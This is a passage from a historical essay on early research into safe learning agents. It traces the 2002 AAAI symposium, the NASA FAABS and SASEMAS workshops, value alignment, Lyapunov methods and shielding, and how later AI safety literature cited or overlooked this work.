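The timing suggests that Perkins and Barto's project ended because people left, rather than because its funding was cut. Their main article appeared in December 2002, the year Perkins finished his thesis, and there is no sign that NSF withdrew its support. A project that depends on a postdoc and a student can end when they leave, even if the sponsor is willing to continue. Research on safe reinforcement learning continued after their project, with papers by Geibel and Wysotzki and by Hans and colleagues.

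Work on learning flight controllers continued while NASA's aeronautics research budget shrank. That budget was $1,057 million in fiscal year 2004, and the agency requested $852 million for 2006, 19% less. The F-15 flights still went ahead in 2006, and Jacklin's and Rushby's work on certification followed in 2008. NASA wanted aircraft that could survive damage and could justify these researchers' work as part of that goal, an advantage Gordon lacked.

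The 2005 cut is the best-documented case of a sponsor stopping related research, but it can only have affected papers due in 2006 or later. The cut may have prevented a revival, particularly if the cancelled project on verifying autonomous systems would have included learning. It cannot explain why Gordon and the FAABS workshops had already turned to other subjects.

This test is rough because the groups published so few papers that one researcher's change of job could look like the decline of a whole subject. Published papers also leave out anyone who applied for funding, didn't get it and moved to other work. Bryson and Hauser's application is known only because they mentioned it in their abstract.

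## Where did the researchers meet, and why did the meetings stop?

One meeting in these years was devoted to safe learning agents, a symposium in Palo Alto, California, from 25 to 27 March 2002. It was one of nine that AAAI held there that spring. Another was called *Collaborative Learning Agents*, so researchers working on learning agents had to choose between the two. FAABS, the series at NASA's Goddard centre, met three times between 2000 and 2004 but covered agents of every kind. Another series, *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (SASEMAS), brought together people from FAABS and the safe learning agents symposium until 2006, but by then learning had almost disappeared from the programme.

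### Ten papers and five ideas of safety

Mike Barley and Hans Guesgen edited the symposium's papers. The ten on AAAI's contents list differ widely in what they count as safe.

| What "safe" meant | Papers |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps to stated limits | *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning Control*; *Automatic Safe Learning of UML Agents*; *Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* |
| People can rely on the agent's behaviour after it learns | *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*; *Are Inductive Learning Algorithms Safe in a Continuous Learning Environment?*; *What Monkeys See and Don't Do* |
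| The agent serves its user's interests | *User-Agent Value Alignment*; *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle* |
| Learning, and what it produces, comes in time | *Safe Learning in Mission-Critical Domains* |
| Agents that adapt do no collective harm (judging by the title) | *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* |

The method in the UML paper was the most similar to Gordon's reverification. UML is a standard set of diagrams for designing software. One of them, the statechart, resembles her finite-state plans. A designer supplies example scenarios and a safety policy, and a program turns the scenarios into a statechart that obeys the policy. If the agent has to learn something after release, a person sends it new scenarios, and the agent uses essentially the same program to extend its statechart, checking it against the policy at each step. Engineers can read and reuse the result. However,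 the agent learns only what somebody shows it. The policy also has to be simple enough for the program to finish in a reasonable time, and the method is mainly for low-level parts of an agent, such as the rules for exchanging messages.

Miller and colleagues had similar plans for Motorola's Driver Advocate. The system would learn new rules about how to warn a particular driver and write them in the same formal language as its original design. That design would include constraints on the system's behaviour. The engineers would prove as many of these as they could, and the system would monitor the rest while the car was in use. The project had only just begun, and Miller and colleagues did not yet know how much experience would justify trusting a new version on its own, or how to tell which constraints affected the safety of drivers and pedestrians.

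Bryson and Hauser looked to animals for examples of safe limits on learning. Pigeons can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid an electric shock, but they can't learn to peck to avoid a shock. Tamarins expect food dropped through an upright S-shaped tube to land directly below the point of release, but when the tube lies flat, they generally expect the food in the right place. In Bryson and Hauser's design for artificial agents, each module likewise learns only about its own kind of task. They accepted that such an agent would sometimes fail to use a helpful new behaviour.

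Bryson and Hauser also connected their idea to verification, since nobody can check in advance every behaviour an agent might learn unless the range of possible changes is small. In this passage they cited a paper Gordon had given at the first FAABS workshop, so at least one group at the symposium knew of the formal methods work. They were waiting for funding when they submitted their paper, and by the time they finished it they had received an exploratory grant from NSF. They wrote of a "safe-learning community", which suggests that the work had a recognisable name in 2002, at least among people at the symposium.

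*Safe Learning in Mission-Critical Domains* mainly argued that research on safe learning cannot ignore time. A learned response may be useless if it comes too late, and so may the learning itself. According to the paper, most existing research ignored both problems. Gordon's work was an exception, because her quick checks were designed for speed.

### What the value alignment proof showed

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who wants different things. The principal tries to find incentives that lead the agent to do what the principal wants. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, applied this problem to a user and a machine. (Here "agent" has its economic meaning as well as its meaning in AI.)

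The usual solutions assume that both sides see the task in similar terms, but a machine has only a few sensors and a few possible actions. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares about both dirt and a vase, but the robot can only measure how much dirt it has collected and cannot tell if the vase is broken. A reward for collecting dirt gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase, and a penalty for breakages would not help, because the robot cannot detect them.

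Shapiro and Schachter identified conditions that are necessary for trust between parties as different as a user and a machine. They proved that these conditions can be created for any user and machine covered by their definitions, however limited the machine's senses. Their proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to create the conditions.

The proof shows less than the title might suggest. It concerns a necessary condition for trust, and meeting that condition may not be enough, so the proof does not establish that the finished machine deserves the user's trust. Shapiro and Schachter partly filled this gap with a set of distinctions that let the user rank agents by how well they can be expected to behave. A ranking helps someone choose between two robots, but even the better one may be too dangerous to use.

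Their approach differed from the others at the symposium by focusing on the agent's values. Gordon's rovers and the UML agents had lists of things they must not do, and somebody had to think of each item. An agent whose values match its user's could in principle avoid a harm that nobody had listed. But if the match is imperfect, better learning may only make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Weld and Etzioni had rejected a similar idea, the utility function, as too slow.

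Shapiro continued in this direction with Langley. Their paper *Separating Skills from Preference* (2002) presented the idea of programming an agent through its rewards to a machine learning conference. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, a paper for a 2003 symposium, Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine existing research on Icarus, a design for agents that use a numerical measure of value to choose between their skills, with existing research on software that adapts to its users. They aimed to make an agent's choices consistent with those of its human user.

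A similar proposal was presented at a 2004 AAAI symposium on long-term collaboration between people and autonomous systems. The proposal treated the danger of unintended effects as a communication problem, which designers could solve by giving the agent a better representation of what its user wants. The phrase "value alignment" became common in AI safety about a decade later.

### Should logic replace reinforcement learning?

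*Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* took the most combative position at the symposium. It defined safe learning agents as agents whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse. It rejected reinforcement learning by that standard because that method relies on emergence, meaning that the behaviour arises from many small numerical adjustments and nobody writes it down as a rule.

The paper recommended two methods that do produce rules. In explanation-based learning, an agent solves a problem, uses what it already knows to work out why the solution worked, and keeps the explanation as a general rule. In inductive logic programming, a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. A robot that has slipped several times might learn the rule "do not climb a ramp if it is wet". An engineer can read that rule, notice that it also rules out wet ramps with a non-slip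 surface, and correct it. A neural network would spread the same lesson over many numbers.

This is a good argument for using rules when a person has to approve each change, but a less convincing one against reinforcement learning. Perkins and Barto's agent had only safe controllers to choose from, so nobody needed to predict or understand its choices. The logic paper leaves out this possibility because it defines safety as predictability alone. An entirely predictable agent can do harm every time, and a pendulum can stay within its limits even when its next swing is hard to predict.

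Logical rules also require that people can describe the world in separate facts, such as "this file has a backup". They are awkward for controlling a motor that must adjust its torque continuously.

### A planner that got worse as it learned

Another paper at the symposium, *Are Inductive Learning Algorithms Safe in a Continuous Learning Environment?*, tested how reliable learned rules are in practice. It called an agent safe if people can trust their predictions of how it will behave, including how learning will change it. Most people expect learning to improve an agent. In particular, they expect it to still be able to solve every problem it could solve before.

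One way to meet this expectation is to have the agent learn in a sandbox, isolated from its real work. That doesn't help an agent that must apply a lesson almost as soon as it has learned it. The paper therefore described an incremental procedure for such agents and reported a test of it on Blackbox, a planning program that had done well in recent competitions. Blackbox had a component called Foil, which learned rules for guiding the search for a plan. Good rules save time by excluding useless possibilities, such as unloading a lorry before it reaches its destination.

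Blackbox became much worse at solving problems under the incremental procedure. This is probably because a rule learned from a few early problems can exclude a step that a later problem needs, such as unloading a lorry halfway so that another vehicle can take over. The experiment involved one planner and one learning program, so it does not show that incremental learning always fails. But the learning program, Foil, is a well-known inductive logic programming system, the kind of learner that the logic paper recommended, and the planner's performance fell sharply even though Foil's rules were readable.

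The result also shows a disagreement with Gordon that neither side seems to have discussed. In her method, an agent that only deletes options never has to reverify its plan. A rule that makes a planner skip possibilities is also a deletion. Such a change is safe by Gordon's definition even if the agent can then do much less, but by the Blackbox paper's definition, the loss of ability is itself a safety failure. A stranded rover, for example, can no longer damage the lander, but it can't deliver any samples either. Researchers who wanted to compare methods would first have had to agree on which of these failures mattered, and one three-day meeting gave them little time to do so.

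### FAABS began with a practical problem

The NASA workshops grew out of engineering work at Goddard. The catalogue record for the second volume of *Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems* dates the idea to 1998, when a group in Code 588 was building its prototype team of agents for satellite ground operations. The group worried about race conditions, the kind of timing error that stopped Remote Agent in flight.

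The group held a workshop in April 2000 to share its experience and find out how others handled such problems. "The response was overwhelming", the organisers wrote in the preface to *Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems*. J Moore, a specialist in computer-checked proof, gave an invited talk, and the proceedings contain 22 papers, 13 posters and reports on two panel discussions. The workshop was considerably larger than the 2002 symposium.

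Most of this enthusiasm was for agents in general. According to dblp's *FAABS 2000* (2001), the first volume opened with a section on verifying agents' "mental states", the beliefs and intentions that a designer attributes to a program. In that section, Massimo Benerecetti and Fausto Giunchiglia applied model checking to systems of several agents. A separate section covered adaptive agents. In her paper, Gordon called for agents that are "adaptive, predictable, and timely", which sums up well what she wanted to achieve with reverification.

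The second volume, from October 2002, had 18 full papers, 5 posters and 9 panel statements and summaries. dblp's *FAABS 2002* (2003) lists one full paper with learning in its title, by Bahram Kimiaghalam, Abdollah Homaifar and Albert Esterline. They used statecharts to describe an agent's role, capturing a specialist's expertise and letting the agent learn to do better. Other contributions listed by researchr covered battlefield agents, naval applications and teaching formal methods.

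The organisers also held a panel on Asimov's laws. Gordon reported on "current progress", and the other two speakers were the science fiction writer James P. Hogan and Yoji Kondo, an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction. Their three statements fill nine pages of the proceedings. The panel suggests that the subject still appealed to the organisers, but Hogan and Kondo were not specialists in verifying agents.

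Judging by titles, learning went from a whole section in 2000 to at least one full paper in 2002 and one in 2004, by Yan Liu and others, on verifying adaptive systems. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper on robot teams may discuss learning without naming it. Even so, learning had a recognised place at the first workshop and had lost it by the third.

The list of editors also changed. According to dblp's *IEEE Workshop on Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems (FAABS)*, Michael Hinchey, James Rash, Walt Truszkowski and Christopher Rouff edited all three volumes, while Gordon helped edit only the first two. The bibliography lists no FAABS workshop after April 2004.

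### SASEMAS kept safety and dropped learning

SASEMAS, which also began in 2004, was the closest thing to a successor that either the symposium or FAABS had, though no one is known to have called it that. Barley, who had co-edited the symposium's papers, was the first-named of the six editors of the SASEMAS book, *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (2009), and Gordon was another. The book contains 22 papers from the workshops of 2004 to 2006, on topics ranging from verification to trust and the protection of agents against attack.

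The publisher's description of *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* still mentions NASA missions in which agents would have to reason about their own safety, and systems that "must learn for themselves" which parts of their environment are dangerous. But none of the 22 titles that dblp lists for the 2009 book refers to learning or adaptation. One paper is about planning to avoid fatal states, another about model checking agents under uncertainty, and a third about how an autonomous spacecraft experiment dealt with anomalies. Gordon, publishing as Spears, contributed a paper on swarms that move like a fluid. The book also included a reprint of Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, which was by then more than a decade old.

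The definition of safety had changed too. The SASEMAS editors defined security as a system's ability to deal with threats that other intelligent agents cause on purpose, and safety as its ability to deal with any other threat to its goals. Taken literally, this definition of safety covers a spacecraft's failing sensor but not the danger Weld and Etzioni had started from, a softbot that deletes irreplaceable documents. The deletion threatens the user's interests, which the definition covers only if the designer has made them part of the agent's goals.

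The last safety workshop took place in Hakodate, Japan, on 8 May 2006, at AAMAS, the main international conference on agents. The conference's schedule, *Workshop Programs* (2006), lists 34 workshops, three of which the organisers had cancelled. Another full-day workshop, *Adaptation and Learning in Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, was held on the same day, so a researcher interested in safe learning could not attend all of both.

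### How many people carried on?

AAAI's contents list gives titles without authors, but other records identify the authors of five of the ten symposium papers:

- Perkins and Barto
- Miller, Massey and Gardner
- Shapiro and Schachter
- Bryson and Hauser
- Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, assuming that the symposium paper on adjustable autonomy had the same authors as their longer article of that year

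The two editors, Barley and Guesgen, and the invited speaker, Chien, bring the total to 15 people. The counts below come from comparing these people with the names attached to the other meetings and with later publications.

| Question | Who or what counts | Number out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Who also ran FAABS? | The five people who edited its volumes | 0 |
| Who went on to SASEMAS? | Everyone who edited or wrote for its book | 4 (Barley, Chien, Scerri and Tambe) |
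| Who published on safe learning again by March 2007? | Any later work on keeping a learning agent within limits or in line with its user's wishes | 3 (Perkins, Barto and Shapiro) |

The second and third figures are minimums, because a search through every author's publications could only raise them. The first figure shows that the two meetings had separate leaders, but their audiences may still have mixed, because it leaves out people who only gave papers at FAABS.

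Of the three who published on safe learning again, only Shapiro is known to have planned a new project. Perkins and Barto published an article in December 2002 on the research they had brought to the symposium. The four who moved to SASEMAS kept working on agent safety, but none of their papers there has learning in its title. Gordon, a FAABS editor, published on adaptive agents again in 2004 and 2006.

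SASEMAS brought the two circles together. Its book has 56 editors and authors, at least seven of whom had taken part in one of the earlier meetings: the four from the symposium, and Gordon, Hinchey and Michael Fisher from FAABS. This overlap shows a connection, but most of the people at SASEMAS had come for other reasons. The core group that might have insisted on learning as a topic was very small, and several of its members had moved to other problems.

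### Why the meetings stopped

AAAI's spring symposia change topics from year to year, so a symposium continues only if somebody proposes it again or starts a workshop elsewhere. The organisers get little help in finding an audience for a second meeting. The official report in AAAI's magazine, *The 2002 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (Karlgren, Kanerva and colleagues, 2002), covered nine symposia in six pages, about two-thirds of a page each. Its 18 authors included Barley and Guesgen. Barley did help to start a new workshop, but he and his colleagues gave it a broader subject, safety and security. This was a sensible choice if they wanted it to last, because it could attract specialists in encryption, medical software and rescue teams as well as the few people who worked on learning.

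The end of FAABS is harder to explain, since its organisers are not known to have given a reason. Lack of money is not an obvious cause, because two Goddard branches were still funding it in 2004. The workshop depended on the same four editors throughout and never passed to a new group. In the 2004 preface, the editors looked forward to more work on autonomic computing, in which systems manage and repair themselves. Hinchey's chapter in the SASEMAS book, written with Roy Sterritt, applied ideas from biology to self-protection in autonomic systems. The organisers may have followed their interests to other meetings.

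Researchers who used formal methods could also present their work elsewhere. The AAMAS programme for 2006 included workshops on computational logic, on declarative languages for agents and on programming multi-agent systems. A researcher with a proof about communicating agents did not need a separate meeting in Maryland every two years. This would explain why nobody stepped in to continue FAABS, but it does not show that competition ended it.

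SASEMAS seems to have ended without a decision to close it, or at least none that its organisers announced. DAIR Lab's *Safety in Multi Agent Systems* (2026), an entry on the website of one contributor's laboratory, gives the forthcoming book the subtitle "The Early Years" and the date 2008. That subtitle suggests that somebody expected the workshops to continue. The book came out in October 2009, more than three years after the last workshop, with the subtitle changed to "Research Results from 2004-2006".

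Researchers again have a meeting that covers both safety and learning. The 2026 Safe AI Workshop, aimed at people who study uncertainty in AI, focuses on learning systems that choose their own actions and pursue objectives over time. Almost the same description would have fit Barley and Guesgen's 2002 symposium.

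## Did the research end or continue under other names?

Research on safe learning agents may have continued under another name. The best reason to think so is that people are still publishing on the same problems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) presented software that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions, and *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still cites Perkins and Barto's 2002 article.

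Researchers inherit an idea if they cite the earlier work or took part in it, and rediscover it if they reach it independently without citing that work. Safe reinforcement learning continued without a break, and Perkins and Barto's use of Lyapunov functions returned after more than a decade. But there is little sign that anyone built on Gordon's reverification, although later researchers solved much of the same problem in another way.

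### Safe reinforcement learning never stopped

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined safe RL as any method of learning a policy with a high expected return where the agent must also perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints, during learning, in use or both. It divided these methods into two families. One changes what the agent tries to maximise, as in the work of Heger and of Geibel and Wysotzki. The other changes how the agent explores, for instance by letting it ask a teacher for help.

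Their overview sorts 37 works into these families. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists 27 works on the narrower subject of Lyapunov functions in RL. Counting the works in both lists by year shows roughly when research was active.

| Years | Safe RL works in García and Fernández's overview | Lyapunov works listed by Kushwaha and Biron |
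|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 5 | 0 |
| 2000–2004 | 9 | 1 |
| 2005–2009 | 8 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 15 | 0 |
| 2015–2019 | After the survey | 6 |
| 2020–2025 | After the survey | 20 |

Work on safe RL as a whole continued without a gap. The overview includes about 1.7 works a year from the 2000s and almost four a year from 2010 to 2013, the last year it covers.

Some of these papers were classed as safety research only in hindsight. García and Fernández acknowledge that some of the methods that use prior knowledge were not designed for risky tasks. For example, the program that won a 2009 helicopter-flying contest started from neural networks that imitated error-free pilots, which helped it learn quickly. The contest was scored on total reward, and a crash lost so much reward that a winning program also had to avoid crashing. García and Fernández grouped such papers with those of Heger or Geibel,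 and so created part of the continuity themselves.

The survey also left out the early work that used proof methods from control engineering or software verification, though it covers most of the early research on cautious agents, including the work of Heger, Borkar, Geibel and Hans. It appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which had published Perkins and Barto's article 13 years before, but it does not cite that article. It cites two other papers by Barto, written with Michael Rosenstein, about learning with a supervisor. It also omits Gordon's work and that of Weld and Etzioni. A student who began with this survey could easily have concluded that nobody had tried to prove a learning agent safe.

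Even in 2022, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) described research on safe RL algorithms as "still in the early stages", although safe control had a long history.

### Lyapunov functions came back after 13 years

Kushwaha and Biron call Perkins and Barto's work the earliest use of Lyapunov functions in RL, and the next entry in their table dates from 2015. They searched mainly for recent work, so they may have missed papers from the years between. The gap also applies only to RL, since control engineers never stopped using Lyapunov functions, including in the proof for the F-15's learning controller.

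In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp and colleagues worked on how to learn safely when the equations of motion are partly unknown, a problem Perkins and Barto had left open. Their agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region. It collects data only inside that region, uses it to improve its model of the system, and then enlarges the region from which it can show that the system will return to its target. Somebody still has to supply the first safe policy, which Kushwaha and Biron consider a drawback.

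Chow and colleagues are the clearest example of later researchers building on the earlier work. Their 2018 paper credits earlier researchers with introducing Lyapunov functions to RL, and the same group's follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), names Perkins. They also removed the main practical obstacle to Perkins and Barto's method, which required the designer to find a suitable Lyapunov function by hand. Chow's program constructs one from any policy that already meets the safety limit.

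The new function L works like a budget. Suppose that each mistake has a cost d and that the expected total cost of a task may not exceed d₀. The budget at the start is at most d₀, and in every state x the agent's policy must satisfy

d(x) + expected L(next state) ≤ L(x)

If L is 0.5 in some state and the immediate cost there is 0.1, the agent may choose only actions that lead to an average L of at most 0.4 in the next state. Every cost is deducted from the budget, so the expected total cannot exceed d₀. The agent can keep changing its policy as long as it meets this condition, so the policies it tries while learning are also safe.

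"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than it had for Perkins and Barto, because the average over many runs stays within the limit but a single run may go far beyond it. Kushwaha and Biron stress this distinction, and they list as an open problem whether such guarantees still hold when a neural network only approximates the Lyapunov function. Chow's group tested the method first in a grid world and then, in 2019, on simulated robots and in real indoor navigation.

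### Safety filters for running systems

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and stepping in before it leaves its safe limits. NASA's F-15 had a simple version, since the conventional controller took over if the aircraft left its permitted range of altitudes. Many RL researchers now use a smoother method based on a barrier function, a number h that is zero or negative as long as the system is safe. At each step k the agent must satisfy

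h(next state) ≤ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. Take a cart on a track that ends 2 metres from the centre on either side. If p is the cart's distance from the centre, a suitable function is h = p² − 4. At p = 1, h is −3. With η = 0.5, the next value of h may be at most −1.5, so the cart may move out to about 1.58 metres but no further in that step. It can get closer and closer to the end of the track without running off it.

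The learner proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition, which is often the same action. But the filter can fail if no available action meets the condition, and it can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. Many researchers now add a Lyapunov condition, which makes the system approach its goal as well as stay safe. According to Kushwaha and Biron, this combination has been the most active part of the subject since 2022, but the two conditions can conflict, especially if the model of the system is uncertain.

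Meanwhile, researchers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery, had been proving such systems safe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) praised this community for formally verifying the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that it had not focused much on modern machine learning, for which formal verification was often not feasible. André Platzer, one of the researchers they cited for the aircraft work, later helped connect the two subjects. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) cites a 2025 paper he co-wrote on adaptive shields.

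### How a shield works

Shielding addresses almost the same problem as reverification, and researchers have developed it continuously since the late 2010s. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in four steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, the same kind of language that Gordon used.
2. The designer also supplies a simplified, finite model of the agent's surroundings, which must allow for everything the real surroundings might do.
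3. A program treats the situation as a game between the agent and its surroundings. It marks every state from which the surroundings could force a violation, whatever the agent does.
4. While the agent learns and works, the shield permits only actions that keep it out of the marked states.

One of their examples is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve that fills it must stay in each position for at least three time steps. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and an open valve can add up to 2 litres per step. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, the level could reach 101 before the agent may close it. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at 95 litres but allows it at 94.

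The shield can come before the learner and supply a list of safe actions, or come after it and correct unsafe choices. Either way, it interferes only when an action could lead to a violation. It does not depend on how the learner works, so the learner can be a neural network.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated task. In a grid of 81 squares, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing the shield took two seconds. In a driving task, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced rules about when to surface for oxygen without changing the learner's performance. Shielded agents also learned faster in the water tank task.

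These are good results, but the designers knew the simulations well and gave the program an exact model in the grid tasks. If a model omits a possible event, a shield built from it can permit a dangerous action. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside and argue that it is unavoidable, because nobody can block unsafe actions without knowing which ones are unsafe.

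### How shielding differs from reverification

| | Reverification | Shielding |
|---|---|---|
| What the program checks | The agent's whole plan | Each action the agent is about to take |
| When the heavy computation takes place | After a learning step that might break a property | Once, before learning starts |
| What the designer must supply | A finite plan for every agent | A finite model of the surroundings |
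| Can the learner be a neural network? | No, unless someone converts it into a finite plan | Yes |
| What happens after a failed check | The agent repairs the plan or tries another change | The shield blocks or replaces the action |

Most of Gordon's paper is about how to recheck a plan quickly after the agent learns. Shielding avoids this problem because a shield does not depend on what the agent has learned, so there is no new plan to check.

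Reverification can still do some things that this kind of shield cannot. The shield can enforce only rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment. These include "the lander never receives while transmitting" and deadlines, which Gordon's response properties could not express. But it cannot enforce "every delivery is eventually followed by a receipt", because however long the lander has waited, the receipt might still come. Gordon's model checker could test this property. Reverification also lets designers find out that a new plan is faulty before anyone uses it, whereas a shielded agent may keep a bad policy and depend on the shield to correct it.

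The logic of shielding is closer to Electric Elves than to Gordon's work, because Scerri and colleagues had also worked backwards from forbidden states to rule out actions in advance. Yet Alshiekh and colleagues list 24 references, and none is to Scerri, Gordon, Perkins and Barto, or any paper from the 2002 symposium. They took the idea of a shield from a 2015 paper on reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to their surroundings. The rest of the theory came from older research on temporal logic. Gordon had also relied on that research for reverification, but there is no evidence that reverification led to shielding.

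Alshiekh and colleagues described safety research in reinforcement learning as "mostly isolated" from safety research in formal methods. The *Safe Learning Agents* symposium had included both on its programme fifteen years earlier.

Shielding has since become a line of research whose papers build on one another. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) cites Alshiekh's paper, García and Fernández's survey and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so by then the literatures had begun to connect. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites versions of shielding for teams of agents, for agents that see only part of their surroundings, and for systems whose behaviour is unknown in advance. Bettina Könighofer, one of Alshiekh's co-authors, helped write at least five of the works cited in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*.

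Current researchers are also trying to make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software that produces the model with a single command, so the user does not have to write or even read it. The software then calculates a shield once, before training. In one test the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, and in another it has to escape an opponent. The shield allows for the worst the opponent could do, so the agent does not have to learn by being caught. The software can produce the model automatically because the agent's surroundings are themselves a computer program. For a power plant or a real aircraft, an engineer would still have to supply the model.

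### What happened to the researchers?

The later publications of five researchers from the early groups show how differently the work could continue.

| Researcher | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Diana Gordon (later Spears) | Reverification | A chapter on adaptive agents in 2006; research on swarms |
| Andrew Barto | Lyapunov design for safe RL | RL in general, including a new edition of his textbook with Richard Sutton in 2018 |
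| Johann Schumann | Verifying NASA's neural flight controllers | A 2010 book on neural networks in high-assurance systems, edited with Yan Liu |
| Michael Fisher | Formal methods for agents, at FAABS | Verifying the decisions of autonomous systems, with Louise Dennis and others (2013) |
| Joanna Bryson | Limits on learning in animals and agents | Co-author of the British *Principles of Robotics* (2011) |

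Schumann stayed closest to his original subject. His co-editor, Liu, had co-written the paper on adaptive systems at the last FAABS workshop. Barto remained central to reinforcement learning, but safety was only a small part of his work. Bryson moved from the design of safe learning to broader questions about how people should build and use robots.

Fisher links FAABS to later research on verifying agent programs. With Dennis and three others, he worked on proving that an agent makes the right decision given what it believes. If a rover's camera misses a rock, the rover may drive into it even though its decision was correct by this standard. Checking only the decision makes verification much easier, because nobody has to model the whole environment, but it leaves out the errors that a learned camera system is likely to make.

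Dennis later turned to learning directly. Her call for papers, Dennis (2018), *Symposium on the Verification of Systems that Learn*, announced a meeting in Liverpool from 4 to 6 April 2018, as part of the convention of the British AI society, AISB. Its topics included verifying neural networks, specifying learned behaviour and ensuring that learning itself is safe ("safe learning"). A British network for the verification of autonomous systems sponsored the symposium.

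The call also explains why the problem had become harder since Gordon's day. People often use machine learning because they cannot write down what they want. An image classifier should recognise objects as well as a person does, but that is hard to express as a formula, and any such formula would be hard to relate to the many numbers in a neural network. Gordon's users, by contrast, could state a rule such as "never deliver while the lander is transmitting", and the states in her agents' plans had names.

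The Liverpool symposium was a new meeting on the same subject, held 16 years after the one in Palo Alto. Dennis's work with Fisher gives the symposium a personal connection to FAABS, but the call does not present it as a successor to either meeting.

### Which early papers did AI safety researchers cite?

In 2015, researchers interested in the long-term effects of AI set out a programme of their own in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. A companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, gave a longer list of topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in 2016 and concentrated on accidents caused by machine learning.

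| Later work | Weld and Etzioni | Gordon | Perkins and Barto | 2002 symposium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | No | No | No | No |
| Russell and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the 2006 chapter | No | No |
| The longer companion survey | Yes | Yes, the 2006 chapter | No | No |
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

The two documents that cite Gordon use the same sentence to do so, so they amount to one citation. That sentence is about partial programs, in which a designer fixes part of an agent's behaviour and lets the agent learn the rest. Neither document discusses her main idea, reverification.

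Gordon's work would have been relevant elsewhere in the 2015 priorities, where Russell and colleagues ask how to verify systems that modify themselves many times in succession. They cite other research instead. Her five-step procedure was a worked example of a simpler case, in which the agent changes a finite table and the program that checks the table stays the same. Russell and colleagues were interested in a harder case, in which a system that improves its own reasoning may also change the checker. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what such a system can prove about its own reliability.

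The term "value alignment" has a similar history. Shapiro and Schachter used it at the 2002 symposium and proved a theorem about the concept. Russell and colleagues cite work from 2014 when they discuss how to align an AI system's values with those of humans, and do not mention the theorem. It had already covered the case of a machine that cannot perceive everything its user cares about, though it would not have solved the newer problem.

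In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues summarised the 1994 call to arms as a proposal to formalise Asimov's First Law, mainly for classical planning. They called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and referred readers to García and Fernández's survey, so their account has the same omissions. One of their suggestions is to let an agent explore only where a trusted policy could still rescue it, as when a helicopter dives towards the ground but can pull out in time. Hans and colleagues had used much the same safeguard on a simulated gas turbine in 2008. Amodei and colleagues do not cite that work, but the survey covers it, so readers could find it there.

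Later researchers usually found early work that belonged to a literature they already used. Chow's group worked on RL and found Perkins. Readers of García and Fernández found Heger and Geibel. Gordon's work fell between machine learning and formal methods, and the researchers who later combined those fields started again from other papers. A missing citation doesn't prove that an author hadn't read a paper, however, and a short list of priorities has room for only a few references.

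### Public money arrived later

The sponsors of the early work later took an interest in safe learning again. Alshiekh and colleagues thank DARPA, NSF, the research organisations of the US Army and Air Force, and the Austrian Science Fund. DARPA had also returned to formal methods with its HACMS programme, which Russell and colleagues cite as a sign of progress in verification, though HACMS aimed to make military software more reliable and did not deal with agents that learn.

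Two later American funding programmes were named after the subject: DARPA's Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, and NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, announced in 2023. No comparable programme is known from around 2000. By 2017, Gordon had long since moved to research on swarms, and Perkins and Barto's project had been over for about 15 years, so this funding came too late to keep the original groups together.

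## Which explanations fit the evidence?

Safe reinforcement learning has continued without a break since the 1990s, NASA's research on learning flight controllers lasted until at least 2008, and Gordon's reverification found almost no successors. A good explanation has to account for these differences as well as for the small size of the whole subject. Six are plausible:

- Few organisations used learning agents, so few needed guarantees about them.
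- The methods suited small explicit plans and did not carry over to large neural networks.
- Sponsors paid for missions, not for safe learning itself.
- The groups disagreed about methods and had no benchmark, meaning a standard task on which researchers compare results.
- Too few students entered the subject.
- The work had no common name or outside advocates, and its references to Asimov may have put people off.

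### What a research movement needs

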